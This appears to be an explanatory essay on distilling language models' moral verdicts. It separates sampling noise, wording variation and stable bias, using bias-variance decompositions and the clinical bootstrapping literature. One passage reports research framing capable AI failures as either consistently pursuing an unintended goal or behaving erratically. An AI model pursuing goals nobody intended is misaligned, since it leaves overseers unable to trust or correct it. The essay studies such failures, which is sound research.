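# Separating noise reduction from correction of systematic error in distilled moral judgment

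## What are noise and systematic error in a model's moral verdicts?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, can give verdicts on moral cases, such as who was at fault in a family quarrel or whether an emergency justifies breaking a promise. Developers can collect these verdicts and use them to train another model. The model that supplies the verdicts is the generator (much of the literature calls it the teacher), and the model that learns from them is the student. Training a student to reproduce a generator's outputs is called distillation. A student can score higher than its generator on a test of moral judgment, which seems odd because it was trained to imitate the generator. The explanation depends on what kind of mistakes the generator makes. Some of its wrong answers occur by chance, and asking again would often produce the right answer, while others recur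 however many times anyone asks.

### One case, a hundred answers

Among the 2,939 dilemmas that van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, one concerns a cup of tea. The narrator's girlfriend suffers from severe anxiety after caffeine. She asks for an Earl Grey, the narrator asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it, and she feels judged. Suppose a developer puts this story to a generator 100 times in exactly the same words and allows two answers. Seventy times the generator answers that the narrator was not at fault, and thirty times that the narrator was. (The split is invented for illustration.)

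The answers differ because a language model generates its verdict anew each time instead of looking up a stored one. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then samples one, drawing it at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likelier tokens; at zero, the software always takes the likeliest. Even then, a hosted model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to server load. The server handles requests in batches, the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order affects the rounding. Some developers cannot adjust temperature anyway. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs them to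 leave it out of their requests.

The verdict probability is the chance that one sample gives a particular verdict, here about 0.7 for "not at fault". The modal verdict is the one that comes up most often. Both can change with the model, the prompt or the temperature. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how social pressure changes models' answers to dilemmas, illustrates the two usual ways to measure a verdict probability. If a provider discloses token probabilities, researchers can read it from them directly. If not, they ask the same question repeatedly and count the verdicts, as the study did with 20 samples at temperature 1. For a probability of 0.7, the margin of error from counting is about nine percentage points either way with 100 answers and about twenty with 20 answers.

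Models differ widely in how much their verdicts vary when the same question is repeated. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) gave healthcare vignettes to 19 model configurations ten times per condition. On scales with five or seven options, the most common answer made up a median of 63 to 84 percent of the ten responses, depending on the question. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran their dilemmas three times at a temperature of 0.4, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time on 96.1 percent of them and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6 percent. A student model trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts at that setting would have little sampling variation to average out, so a large gain in its score would need another explanation.

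Distillation turns such answers into training data. The developer gathers thousands of cases, asks the generator for a verdict on each, often only once, and stores the pairs. With a single query about the tea story, there is a 30 percent chance that the stored verdict is the generator's minority answer. Fine-tuning then adjusts the student's internal numbers so that it assigns more probability to the stored verdicts. Finally, the developer tests both the student and the generator on new cases, comparing their answers with reference verdicts, which are the answers the evaluation counts as right. This comparison can be made whether or not moral cases have right answers.

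### Noise, wording and stable error

Sampling noise is the variation among the hundred answers to the tea story. If the reference verdict is "not at fault", the generator errs 30 times in 100. Correcting most of these errors takes little compute with a majority vote, which takes the most frequent verdict among several samples. With 15 samples, the vote returns "not at fault" about 95 times in 100.

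Wording variation is a change in the answer across logically equivalent versions of a case. Another story from the forum concerned an old gaming chair that an ex had told the narrator to keep. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had it retold in the third person, with "the main person" in place of "I", at least three of their four models changed their verdict. Over the whole collection, third-person retellings changed 27.3 percent of verdicts. Trivial edits, such as an added remark about the weather, changed 7.5 percent, which is no more than the rate at which verdicts changed when the models were rerun on an unchanged text (4 to 13 percent, depending on the model). Only the excess over that rate is an effect of the wording. Some of the excess may be reasonable because, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede, a change of narrator can subtly change who seems responsible.

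A model's verdicts can change with the wording of a question even when sampling is off. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) turned sampling off in the models it ran locally and had them pick one of two options or neither. Informal or colloquial phrasing still changed about 12 percent of a Llama model's decisions, an effect that repeating a single wording would not have revealed. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) distinguishes the action likelihood, which is measured for one fixed form of a question, from the marginal action likelihood, which averages over several forms.

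Now suppose that the reference verdict on the tea story is "at fault". With the same 70 to 30 split, the generator's modal verdict is wrong, and a majority vote over 15 samples returns the wrong answer about 95 times in 100. This is a stable error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, with two possible answers, the majority of unlimited samples is right when the chance of a correct answer is above one half and wrong when it is below. A stable error can therefore coexist with a good deal of sampling noise, because "stable" describes the modal verdict and single answers may still vary.

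Stable errors come in two kinds. One is the case-specific error, which no rule would have predicted and which doesn't help anyone predict the next error. For example, a generator might reliably blame a guest who left a wedding early to feed a neighbour's cat, but give the right verdict on guests who left early to walk a dog, collect a child or catch a train.

A shared bias, by contrast, is one tendency that produces wrong verdicts on many cases. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm through action more harshly than equal harm through inaction, is a well-studied candidate. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, describe a severely injured deer and a friend who could end its suffering by killing it. In one version the friend will act only if told to go ahead; in the other the friend will act unless someone objects. A model that answers "no" both to telling the friend to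 go ahead and to objecting lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. If the difference between acting and standing by carries no moral weight of its own here (some philosophers would dispute that), at least one of the answers is wrong. Gemma-3-12B answered "no" to both questions on 55 percent of 218 such pairs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on 6 percent. These pairs are hard cases, chosen because simulated philosophers disagreed about them. Eight models averaged 30 percent on them and 17 percent on randomly drawn pairs.

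People often use "systematic error" for any error that resampling fails to remove. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that usage. It measures a fixed model's bias on each question as its tendency to pick a specific incorrect answer, so the cat and deer errors would both count. Here the term covers only shared bias, because an error can be stable without following a pattern across cases. The cat error persists when its own case is resampled, but across thousands of cases it is one of many unrelated errors.

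This matters for training because a student learns from many cases at once. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and compared the direction in which correct and corrupted labels push a model. Randomly flipping up to 30 percent of the labels preserved the direction, but flipping the same share by a common rule, which selected the longest correct and the shortest incorrect solutions, destroyed it. This result may not carry over to distilled moral verdicts, because mathematics has checkable answers and their method rewarded a model's own attempts. Still, it is a reason to distinguish the two sorts of stable error.

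### The back of the target

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021), illustrates the difference between noise and bias with four teams at a shooting range. Each team has five members, who share a rifle and fire one shot each. Team A's shots are tightly grouped around the bullseye. Team B's are just as tightly grouped but off to one side, perhaps because of a bent gunsight. Team C's are scattered around the centre, and Team D's are both scattered and off to one side. If the targets are turned over so that the bullseye is hidden, anyone can still see that C and D are noisy, but nobody can tell whether A or B shot better.

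A researcher could measure the 70 to 30 split in the hundred answers to the tea story without knowing which verdict is right. Determining which group is right requires a reference verdict. Measuring a model's consistency, or whether it gives the same verdict under repetition or equivalent wording, therefore doesn't establish its validity, or whether that verdict is right. *SaGE* (2024), an early framework for measuring moral consistency in language models, reported that accuracy and consistency are not directly related.

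The target image needs two changes to fit moral verdicts. First, the positions of shots can be averaged, and Team C's average lies near the bullseye even if every shot missed. "At fault" and "not at fault" have no midpoint, so a majority vote returns the more frequent verdict. Second, distinguishing a case-specific error from a shared bias requires a row of targets, one for each case. Case-specific errors would appear as tight clusters that miss in different directions on different targets, while a shared bias, like a bent gunsight, would put every cluster low and to the left.

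The book also divides noise by its source. In *Noise*, a summary of the book's main ideas, Sibony and Sunstein imagine two judges in one courthouse who sentence the same ten offenders. If one judge is harsher on average, the difference is level noise. If a judge would decide the same case differently when she is tired, that is occasion noise. If the two would rank the ten offenders differently, because one is especially lenient toward a kind of defendant and the other is not, that is pattern noise, which is often the largest of the three.

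Occasion noise is a good match for sampling noise, since in both the same judge gives different answers to the same case. A language model that samples its answers is an exception to Sibony and Sunstein's claim that algorithms are noise-free because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. Wording variation is less similar to occasion noise. Something irrelevant changes the verdict, as it does with a tired judge, but unlike a bad morning, a particular wording can have the same effect every time it is used.

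Level noise requires several judges, so a single generator has none. Its counterpart appears when researchers compare models. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), GPT-4.1 cleared the narrator with the verdict "not the asshole" in 79 to 85 percent of 1,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 55 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 51 percent. Across the three models, this difference in leniency is noise. If a developer uses GPT-4.1 as the only generator and the reference verdicts are stricter, its leniency becomes a shared bias in the training data. "Shared" here means that one generator makes the same error in many cases, whereas Kahneman and his co-authors use "bias" for an error that most judges have in common.

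Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, split pattern noise into a stable part and occasion noise. The stable part, such as one judge's lasting quirk about one defendant, resembles case-specific error. But the three researchers object to calling it noise at all, because they see what stays constant in a judge's decisions as a judgment policy, which often reflects an honest difference of opinion. A policy such as leniency towards repeat offenders affects many cases, so where it leads to wrong verdicts, it belongs with shared bias. Stable pattern noise thus includes both sorts of stable error, and telling them apart requires looking at how the mistakes are spread over cases.

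### What a higher score can mean

Suppose a generator judges 1,000 cases with two possible verdicts each. Its modal verdict is right on 800 cases and wrong on 200, and it gives its modal verdict 70 percent of the time on every case. If it answers each case once, its expected score is 62 percent, with 560 right answers from the 800 cases and 60 by chance from the 200. Three hypothetical students each score 70 percent on the same cases. The repair rate in the table is the share of the generator's 200 stable errors on which the student's modal verdict is right.

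| Model | Gives its modal verdict | Modal verdict right | Repair rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 70% of the time | 800 cases | – | 62% |
| Student that only averages | 83% of the time | 800 cases | 0% | 70% |
| Student that only corrects | 70% of the time | 1,000 cases | 100% | 70% |
| Student that does some of both | 75% of the time | 900 cases | 50% | 70% |

The student that only averages is more consistent than its generator but makes the same 200 stable errors. The student that only corrects has the right modal verdict every time, though its verdicts vary as much as the generator's. An evaluator who sees a rise from 62 percent to 70 percent cannot tell which of the two students they are evaluating.

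The difference matters considerably to people who take the student's advice. van Nuenen and Sachdeva point to research in which some users rated models' moral advice as comparable to human counsel or more trustworthy. Averaging gives such users the right answer more often on the 800 cases where the generator tends to be right. On the other 200, it reduces the share of right answers from the 30 percent that the generator got by luck to 17 percent.

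People who consult the model are also less likely to see it contradict itself, which might have warned them to think twice or ask a friend. If a model's answers split 70 to 30, someone who asks the same question three times has a 63 percent chance of seeing a contradiction. If training has pushed the split to 95 to 5, the chance falls to 14 percent. Suppose the question is whether to arrange an operation for a parent, and the student has inherited omission bias. It will advise against arranging the operation, but would have advised letting it go ahead if it had already been scheduled, even though the medical facts are the same. Someone who asks again will usually get the same advice and may easily mistake it for confirmation.

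## How is moral error divided into bias and variance?

A model's error rate includes both chance errors and stable errors. Statisticians separate them by splitting error into bias, the distance between a model's typical answer and the right one, and variance, the scatter of single answers around the typical one. There is one standard way to do this for quantities such as weights or prices, but there are several for verdicts, because the typical answer can be the average of all the answers or the most frequent one. A student can therefore look less biased than its generator under one definition and more biased under another.

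Both definitions work one case at a time. "Bias" in the formulas below therefore includes case-specific errors as well as shared bias.

### Squared error

If the right verdict on a case is coded as 1 and the wrong one as 0, an answer's squared error is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. The expected squared error is therefore 1 − p, the ordinary error rate, where p is the probability that a single sample from the model is right.

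The average answer is p. It falls short of the target by 1 − p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². Single answers scatter around p. With probability p an answer lies 1 − p above the average, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below. The variance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Adding the two parts gives back the error rate:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The generator answers "not at fault" 70 times in 100 on the story about the cup of tea. If that is the reference verdict, p is 0.7, and the error of 0.30 consists of 0.09 squared bias and 0.21 variance. If the reference verdict is "at fault", p is 0.3, and the error of 0.70 consists of 0.49 squared bias and 0.21 variance. The variance is the same in both cases because it depends only on the model's answers. *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* (James, 2003) requires this of any definition of variance.

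Under this definition, squared bias is above zero on every case where the model is less than certain of the right answer, even if the reference verdict is "not at fault" and the generator usually gives that verdict. Squared bias is therefore not a count of stable errors.

The textbook formula has a third term for randomness in the target, such as disagreement among the people who supply reference verdicts. With one fixed reference verdict per case, that term is zero. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, extended the squared-error approach to classification, partly to avoid the negative variances that earlier proposals allowed. In James's restatement, their squared bias for two possible answers is the squared difference between the model's probability of an answer and the target's. With a fixed reference verdict, this is the formula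 above.

When the target is divided, their definition can assign more bias to the model that agrees with readers more often. Suppose 70 percent of readers think the narrator was not at fault. A model that always says so agrees with a random reader 70 percent of the time, yet its squared bias is 0.09. A model that says so 70 percent of the time has no bias but agrees with a random reader only 58 percent of the time. James objects that people generally want a classifier to match the target, and have no particular reason to want its probabilities to match the target's.

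### The modal verdict

Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss*, defined a model's typical answer, or "main prediction", as the one that differs least, on average, from all the answers the model gives. This definition works for different ways of scoring errors. Under squared error, the main prediction is the mean. Under zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it is the most frequent answer, so for a moral verdict it is the verdict the model gives most often.

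Let B be 1 if the modal verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that a single answer departs from the modal verdict. With two possible verdicts,

error = B + (1 − 2B)V

If the modal verdict is right, B is 0 and the error is V, because the model is wrong exactly when it departs from that verdict. If the modal verdict is wrong, B is 1 and the error is 1 − V, because there are only two verdicts and the model is right exactly when it departs from the modal one. In the tea story, V is 0.3 either way, so the error is 0.3 if the modal verdict is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, as before.

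The change of sign means that variance lowers error wherever the modal verdict is wrong, because it occasionally produces a correct answer. Domingos calls the average of (1 − 2B)V over all cases the net variance. It is the harm from variance where the model tends to be right, minus the benefit where the model tends to be wrong. In a longer version of the paper, *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, he limited the depth of decision trees (classifiers that apply a sequence of simple tests) on 30 datasets and found that the helpful variance typically offset a large fraction of the harmful variance.

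James likewise separates two quantities that are usually both called variance. "Variance" is the amount of scatter, and the "variance effect" is the change in error that the scatter causes. The two are equal under squared error, but for verdicts the variance effect can be negative while the variance is positive, which means that the scatter reduces error.

Variance helps less when there are more than two verdicts. Suppose the generator can also answer "both at fault", and its answers to the tea story are 70 percent "not at fault", 20 percent "at fault" and 10 percent "both". If the reference verdict is "at fault", V is still 0.3, but only two thirds of the answers that differ from the modal one are right, so the error is 0.8 instead of 0.7. James constructs two classifiers with the same variance on a three-way question. Compared with always giving the modal answer, variance lowers the first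 classifier's error by one percentage point and raises the second's by eleven, because most of the second's non-modal answers are in the least likely category.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, used a mode-based split to find out why a language model can answer a factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They called the gap bias if the most frequent answer differed between the languages, and variance if it was the same but came up less reliably. From ten responses per question, they estimated that variance explained the gap on about 90 percent of the questions in one test and 95 percent in the other. They measured bias against the model's own answer in the original language, which shows that a researcher can measure this kind of bias against any standard, right or wrong.

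Turning sampling off may not produce a model's most common verdict, because always taking the most likely next token does not guarantee the most likely final answer, particularly if the model reasons at length before answering. In their study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked when an organisation called Kreeda Bharti was founded (the answer is 1992). Its answers averaged 1991.7 at the default temperature, but at temperature zero it answered 1986 every time.

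### One hundred cases before and after training

Suppose a generator judges 100 cases with two possible verdicts. It is right 80 percent of the time on 70 of them and 30 percent of the time on the other 30. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, so its error is 0.35.

Under squared error, each of the 70 cases has a squared bias of 0.2² = 0.04 and a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Each of the other 30 has a squared bias of 0.7² = 0.49 and a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Averaged over all 100 cases, the squared bias is 0.028 + 0.147 = 0.175 and the variance is 0.112 + 0.063 = 0.175, so each makes up half of the error.

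If the modal verdict is taken as the typical answer, the same error of 0.35 divides differently. The modal verdict is wrong on 30 cases, so the average of B is 0.30. Departures from the modal verdict add 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the overall error on the other 70 cases and subtract 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on the 30, so the net variance is 0.05.

Suppose an averaging student always gives the generator's most common verdict on each case. A correcting student's verdicts vary as the generator's do, but on ten of the 30 difficult cases its chance of being right has risen from 30 to 80 percent.

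| | Generator | Averaging student | Correcting student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| Error | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Squared bias | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Variance, p(1 − p) | 0.175 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Share of cases with a wrong modal verdict (average B) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Net variance | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

The averaging student gains five percentage points in accuracy without changing any modal verdict, yet its squared bias rises from 0.175 to 0.30. On the 70 cases where the generator was usually right, squared bias falls to zero. On the other 30, it rises from 0.49 to 1 per case because the student now gives the wrong verdict every time. An evaluator could therefore correctly report that training increased bias, using squared error, or left it unchanged, using the modal verdict.

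Squared bias can also fall while every stable error remains. If a student matched the generator on the 70 cases and was right 40 percent of the time on the other 30, its squared bias would fall from 0.175 to 0.136, but the same 30 modal verdicts would still be wrong. A claim that "bias fell" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator states which definition was used. Under squared error, it means the chances of a right answer have moved closer to 1, with the largest shortfalls counting most. Under the mode-based split, it means fewer modal verdicts are wrong.

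B is the better measure of whether a student has corrected its generator's stable errors, since a stable error is by definition a case where B is 1. But B is crude because it has a threshold at 50 percent. A student whose chance of being right rises from 49 to 51 percent has repaired a stable error, while one that goes from 5 to 45 percent has not, even though the second change is twenty times as large. With few samples, an evaluator can also easily mistake the modal verdict on a case near 50 percent. Squared bias reflects both changes and has no such threshold, so it is a useful second measure.

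Neither number reveals whether the 30 stable errors have anything in common. If a shared bias has a direction, as leniency does, it shows up once the errors keep their signs. For each case, take the model's probability of answering "at fault" and subtract 1 if the reference verdict is "at fault" or 0 if it is not. The average squared bias then splits again:

average squared bias = (average difference)² + variance of the differences across cases

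Suppose that on all 30 difficult cases the generator tends to clear a narrator whom the reference verdict blames, and that the reference verdicts on the other 70 cases are evenly split. The reference verdicts then blame 65 narrators. The generator blames 44 on average, which is 21 too few, so the average difference is −0.21 per case. The square of this difference, about 0.044, is the part of the 0.175 that comes from overall leniency. The averaging student blames only 35 narrators, which is 30 too few. Averaging makes the model more lenient without changing any modal verdict, because it removes the correct verdicts that the generator sometimes gave by chance on the difficult cases.

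If 15 of the stable errors had been too lenient and 15 too harsh, the average difference would have been zero for both models, but they could still have shared a bias. Omission bias, for instance, can push verdicts on actions and omissions in opposite directions, so its effects cancel in an overall average. To find it, an evaluator would have to calculate the average difference separately for actions and omissions.

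### Variance as a share of error

Hägele and colleagues applied the distinction to language models to learn how more capable systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, which would appear as bias, or it might behave erratically, which would appear as variance.

Their main measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. It is zero if the model is certain and right, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If y stands for the right answer, f for the model's probabilities on one run and f̄ for its typical probabilities, the split is

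expected error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + expected KL(f̄ ‖ f)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term plays the role of squared bias and the second that of variance. The distribution f̄ is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over many runs, converting the results back to probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. This is a geometric mean, whereas squared error uses an ordinary mean.

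They define error-incoherence as the sum of the variances over a set of questions divided by the sum of the errors. It ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent. They also compute bias and variance under zero-one loss, but not the ratio, because the variance term changes sign in Domingos's decomposition. In the example of the 100 cases, the generator's average B of 0.30 and average V of 0.23 add up to 0.53. The actual error is only 0.35, so the unadjusted V is not a share of the error.

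To estimate the two terms, they generally collected at least 30 samples per question. On two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three samples with each set. Their variance therefore includes some effects of the surrounding prompt as well as sampling noise. In older work, variance has a different meaning, which Domingos used: the differences between models that a developer would get by training on different data.

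This difference matters in distillation. Suppose a developer stored only one verdict for the tea story, that verdict happened to be the generator's minority answer, and the student learned to give it every time. If an evaluator resamples this student, the error is stable and counts as bias. If the evaluator instead trains several students on fresh sets of the generator's verdicts, most of them won't make the error, so it counts as variance. An evaluator therefore has to say what was allowed to vary before calling an error noise.

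Hägele and colleagues also state that "bias is only defined relative to a target", and they chose their tasks accordingly. Besides the two tests, they used programming problems with automatic checks and multiple-choice safety questions with a desired answer. When they removed the options from the safety questions and let models answer freely, there was no clear target, so they reported only how much the answers varied, using numerical representations of the text. For moral verdicts, the reference verdicts have to serve as the target, so anyone who disputes them also disputes the size of the bias.

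Their most consistent finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. They acknowledge that these questions also tend to be harder, and the post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined. But they also compared answers to the same question, separating those with above-median reasoning length from the rest. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer answers, at about the same accuracy.

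Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Larger Gemma 3 models were also more incoherent on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models were not. In a synthetic task, small models learned to imitate the steps of an optimisation algorithm, and their bias fell faster than their variance as model size increased. The algorithm always took the same step from the same position, so the training data contained no noise for the models to average away.

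The result closest to distillation comes from ensembling, which combines several answers into one. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and squared bias stayed the same.

They averaged probabilities without forcing the result into a verdict, which is why their result differs from the example of the 100 cases, where averaging raised the squared bias. A student that reported the generator's average, a probability of 0.8 on the 70 cases and 0.3 on the other 30, would have no variance and the same squared bias as the generator, 0.175. The squared bias rises to 0.30 only when the student has to turn 0.8 into "yes" and 0.3 into "no". A developer can therefore report either an unchanged bias or a much larger one for the same student, depending on whether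 the student is tested on probabilities or verdicts.

### Comparing a student with its generator

Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can change when either bias or variance changes. This makes it an unreliable way to compare a student with its generator, even though a fall from two thirds in the generator to zero in the student would suggest that training had removed the noise.

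In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) worked out the KL version for samples that are single answers instead of sets of probabilities. Apart from a constant that cancels in the ratio, the error is the share of samples that miss the right answer, the variance is the share that differ from the most common answer, and the bias is the error minus the variance. When the most common answer is right, the error and variance are equal, so the bias is zero and all of the error counts as variance.

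They illustrated this with invented answers, which they scored with the original paper's code. Although two models depart from their usual answer equally often, one that gives the right answer eight times out of nine has an error-incoherence of 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine has 0.125.

Applied to the 100 cases, with one verdict per case, the approximation gives these values:

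| Model | Departures from the modal verdict | Wrong verdicts | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 23 | 35 | 0.66 |
| Averaging student | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Correcting student | 22 | 30 | 0.73 |
| Student that is right 80% of the time on every case | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |

The correcting student has higher error-incoherence than its generator, even though it has repaired a third of the stable errors and varies slightly less. The student in the last row has no stable errors left and has the worst possible value. For the averaging student, error-incoherence falls to zero, so bias accounts for all of its error, up from about a third of the generator's. This student has exactly the same 30 systematic errors as the generator, but someone who saw only these shares might conclude that training had introduced new ones. Switching to squared error doesn't help much, since the ratio is then 0.50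 for the generator, 0 for the averaging student and 0.57 for the correcting one.

Graham and colleagues argue that this alone could produce the reported trend with model size. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, they compared error-incoherence with four other measures, including how often two samples disagree and how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest model than in the smallest for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The other four measures were all lower in the largest model for both of these families and for Llama 3. The larger models therefore gave more consistent answers, and variance made up a larger share of their errors in two of the families mainly because they had fewer stable errors.

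A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, had raised a similar objection. It describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as almost entirely incoherent although it hardly ever errs. In the discussion of the post, members of the research team accepted that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also stressed that the measure describes the relative contribution of variance to the error, not how the overall error changes.

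That is a fair defence of the measure for its original purpose, which was to describe what a model's failures look like. It also explains why the finding about longer and shorter answers to the same question holds up better than the one about model size. The longer and shorter answers are nearly equal in accuracy, so a higher share of variance means more variance. When a student has outscored its generator, the two error rates are unequal by construction, and a higher share need not mean more variance. Reporting the counts is more informative in that case. For the averaging student, wrong modal verdicts stayed at 30 while departures from the modal verdict fell from 23 to none. For the correcting student, wrong modal verdicts fell from 30 to 20 and departures barely changed.

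## Why can an imitator outperform the judge it imitates?

An averaging student outscores its generator even though it learned only from the generator's verdicts. Psychologists found the same effect with people around 1970, when they fitted formulas to experts' judgments without using the right answers. The formulas often came closer to the right answers than the experts did. The usual explanation is that experts apply their own policies inconsistently, and the formulas remove that inconsistency.

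### Formulas fitted to clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the work of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Each psychologist had rated the same 861 patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, after reading a personality-test profile of 11 scores for each patient. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced the ratings. The regression did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, so each model imitated only the psychologist's judgment.

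Goldberg then compared the psychologists' and models' judgments with the diagnoses. He measured agreement by correlation, which is 0 when there is no linear relationship and 1 when there is a perfect positive one. The typical psychologist reached 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The most accurate psychologist reached 0.39 and the most accurate model 0.43. These gains are small, but they required no new information about the patients. Models fitted to a small set of cases also tended to beat the psychologists on new cases.

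He attributed the gain to human unreliability. A clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue or illness makes him rate the same profile differently, whereas a weighted sum always gives the same answer. One of the study's comparisons supports this explanation. He averaged the 29 ratings of each profile, which should cancel much of the random variation. The averaged judge scored 0.35, and a model fitted to the averaged ratings scored slightly less, 0.33. Averaging had apparently already removed most of the noise, so the model had little left to improve.

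Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of that judge "bootstrapping". In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) counted 26 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists as outperformed by their own models. He also cited his 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students, while a model of the committee's ratings correlated 0.25 with those later ratings.

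Colin Camerer concluded in a 1981 review that bootstrapping works well across different types of judgment, but Kaufmann and Wittmann point out in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) that his review included laboratory tasks. In *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), Karelaia and Hogarth collected results on 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. On average, judges reached a correlation of 0.55 with the right answers, and models of the judges reached an estimated 0.64.

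### The lens model equation

These studies share a framework, the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. A judge cannot see the right answer directly and has to infer it from cues, such as test scores or the features of a story. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to the right answers and another to the judge's answers. The lens model equation then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

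rₐ = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

- rₐ, called achievement, is the correlation between the judge's answers and the right ones.
- Re is the correlation between the right answers and the weighted sum that fits them best. It measures how predictable the task is from these cues, whoever is judging.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's answers and the weighted sum that fits those best. It measures how consistently the judge follows a fixed weighting.
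- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge's weights produce the same ranking of cases, at the same relative distances, as the best weights do.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge's departures from the weighted sum tend to be in the right direction, which suggests knowledge that the sum has missed.

A model of the judge follows its own weights perfectly, so its Rs is 1. The second term of the equation is then zero, because √(1 − 1²) = 0, and the model's accuracy is G · Re.

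Suppose a judge rates how much blame people deserve, using four features of each story. The reference ratings give the first and third features twice as much weight as the second and fourth, but the judge does the reverse. Dawes's arithmetic for a similar mistake gives a G of 0.8 if the features are uncorrelated. Let Re be 0.7, Rs be 0.8 and C be zero. The judge's ratings then correlate with the reference ratings at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448, and those of the model of the judge at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

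A model with the right weights would score 0.70. The imitator gained 0.112 by being consistent, but it cannot gain the remaining 0.14 because it copied the judge's weights. G is 0.8 for both. Misweighting is a shared bias because it distorts the rating of every story in which the neglected features matter, and the imitator applies it more consistently than the judge did.

In two analyses of real judges, correcting the weights would also have improved accuracy more than removing the inconsistency. In Goldberg's data, replacing the typical psychologist with a model raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.31, but the best possible weights would have raised it to 0.46. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's 259 tasks, the correlation averaged 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their models, while Re, the correlation for the best weights, averaged 0.79.

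However, Rs measures more than noise. It falls below 1 when a judge changes an answer from one day to the next, and also when the judge uses the cues consistently but in a way that no weighted sum can express. For example, a judge who always blames guests for leaving a wedding to feed a cat, and never for leaving to walk a dog, is perfectly repeatable. A regression that only has a cue for "left early to look after an animal" would lose this distinction, while a majority vote over the same judge's repeated answers would preserve it.

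### When the model loses valid knowledge

Smoothing does harm if the quirk was right. Subtracting the judge's accuracy from the model's gives the gain from bootstrapping:

gain = G · Re · (1 − Rs) − C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

In the example above, the gain is 0.112 when C is 0 and falls to 0 when C reaches about 0.26. If C is 0.4, the judge scores 0.62 and the model still scores 0.56, so the model does worse than the judge it imitates.

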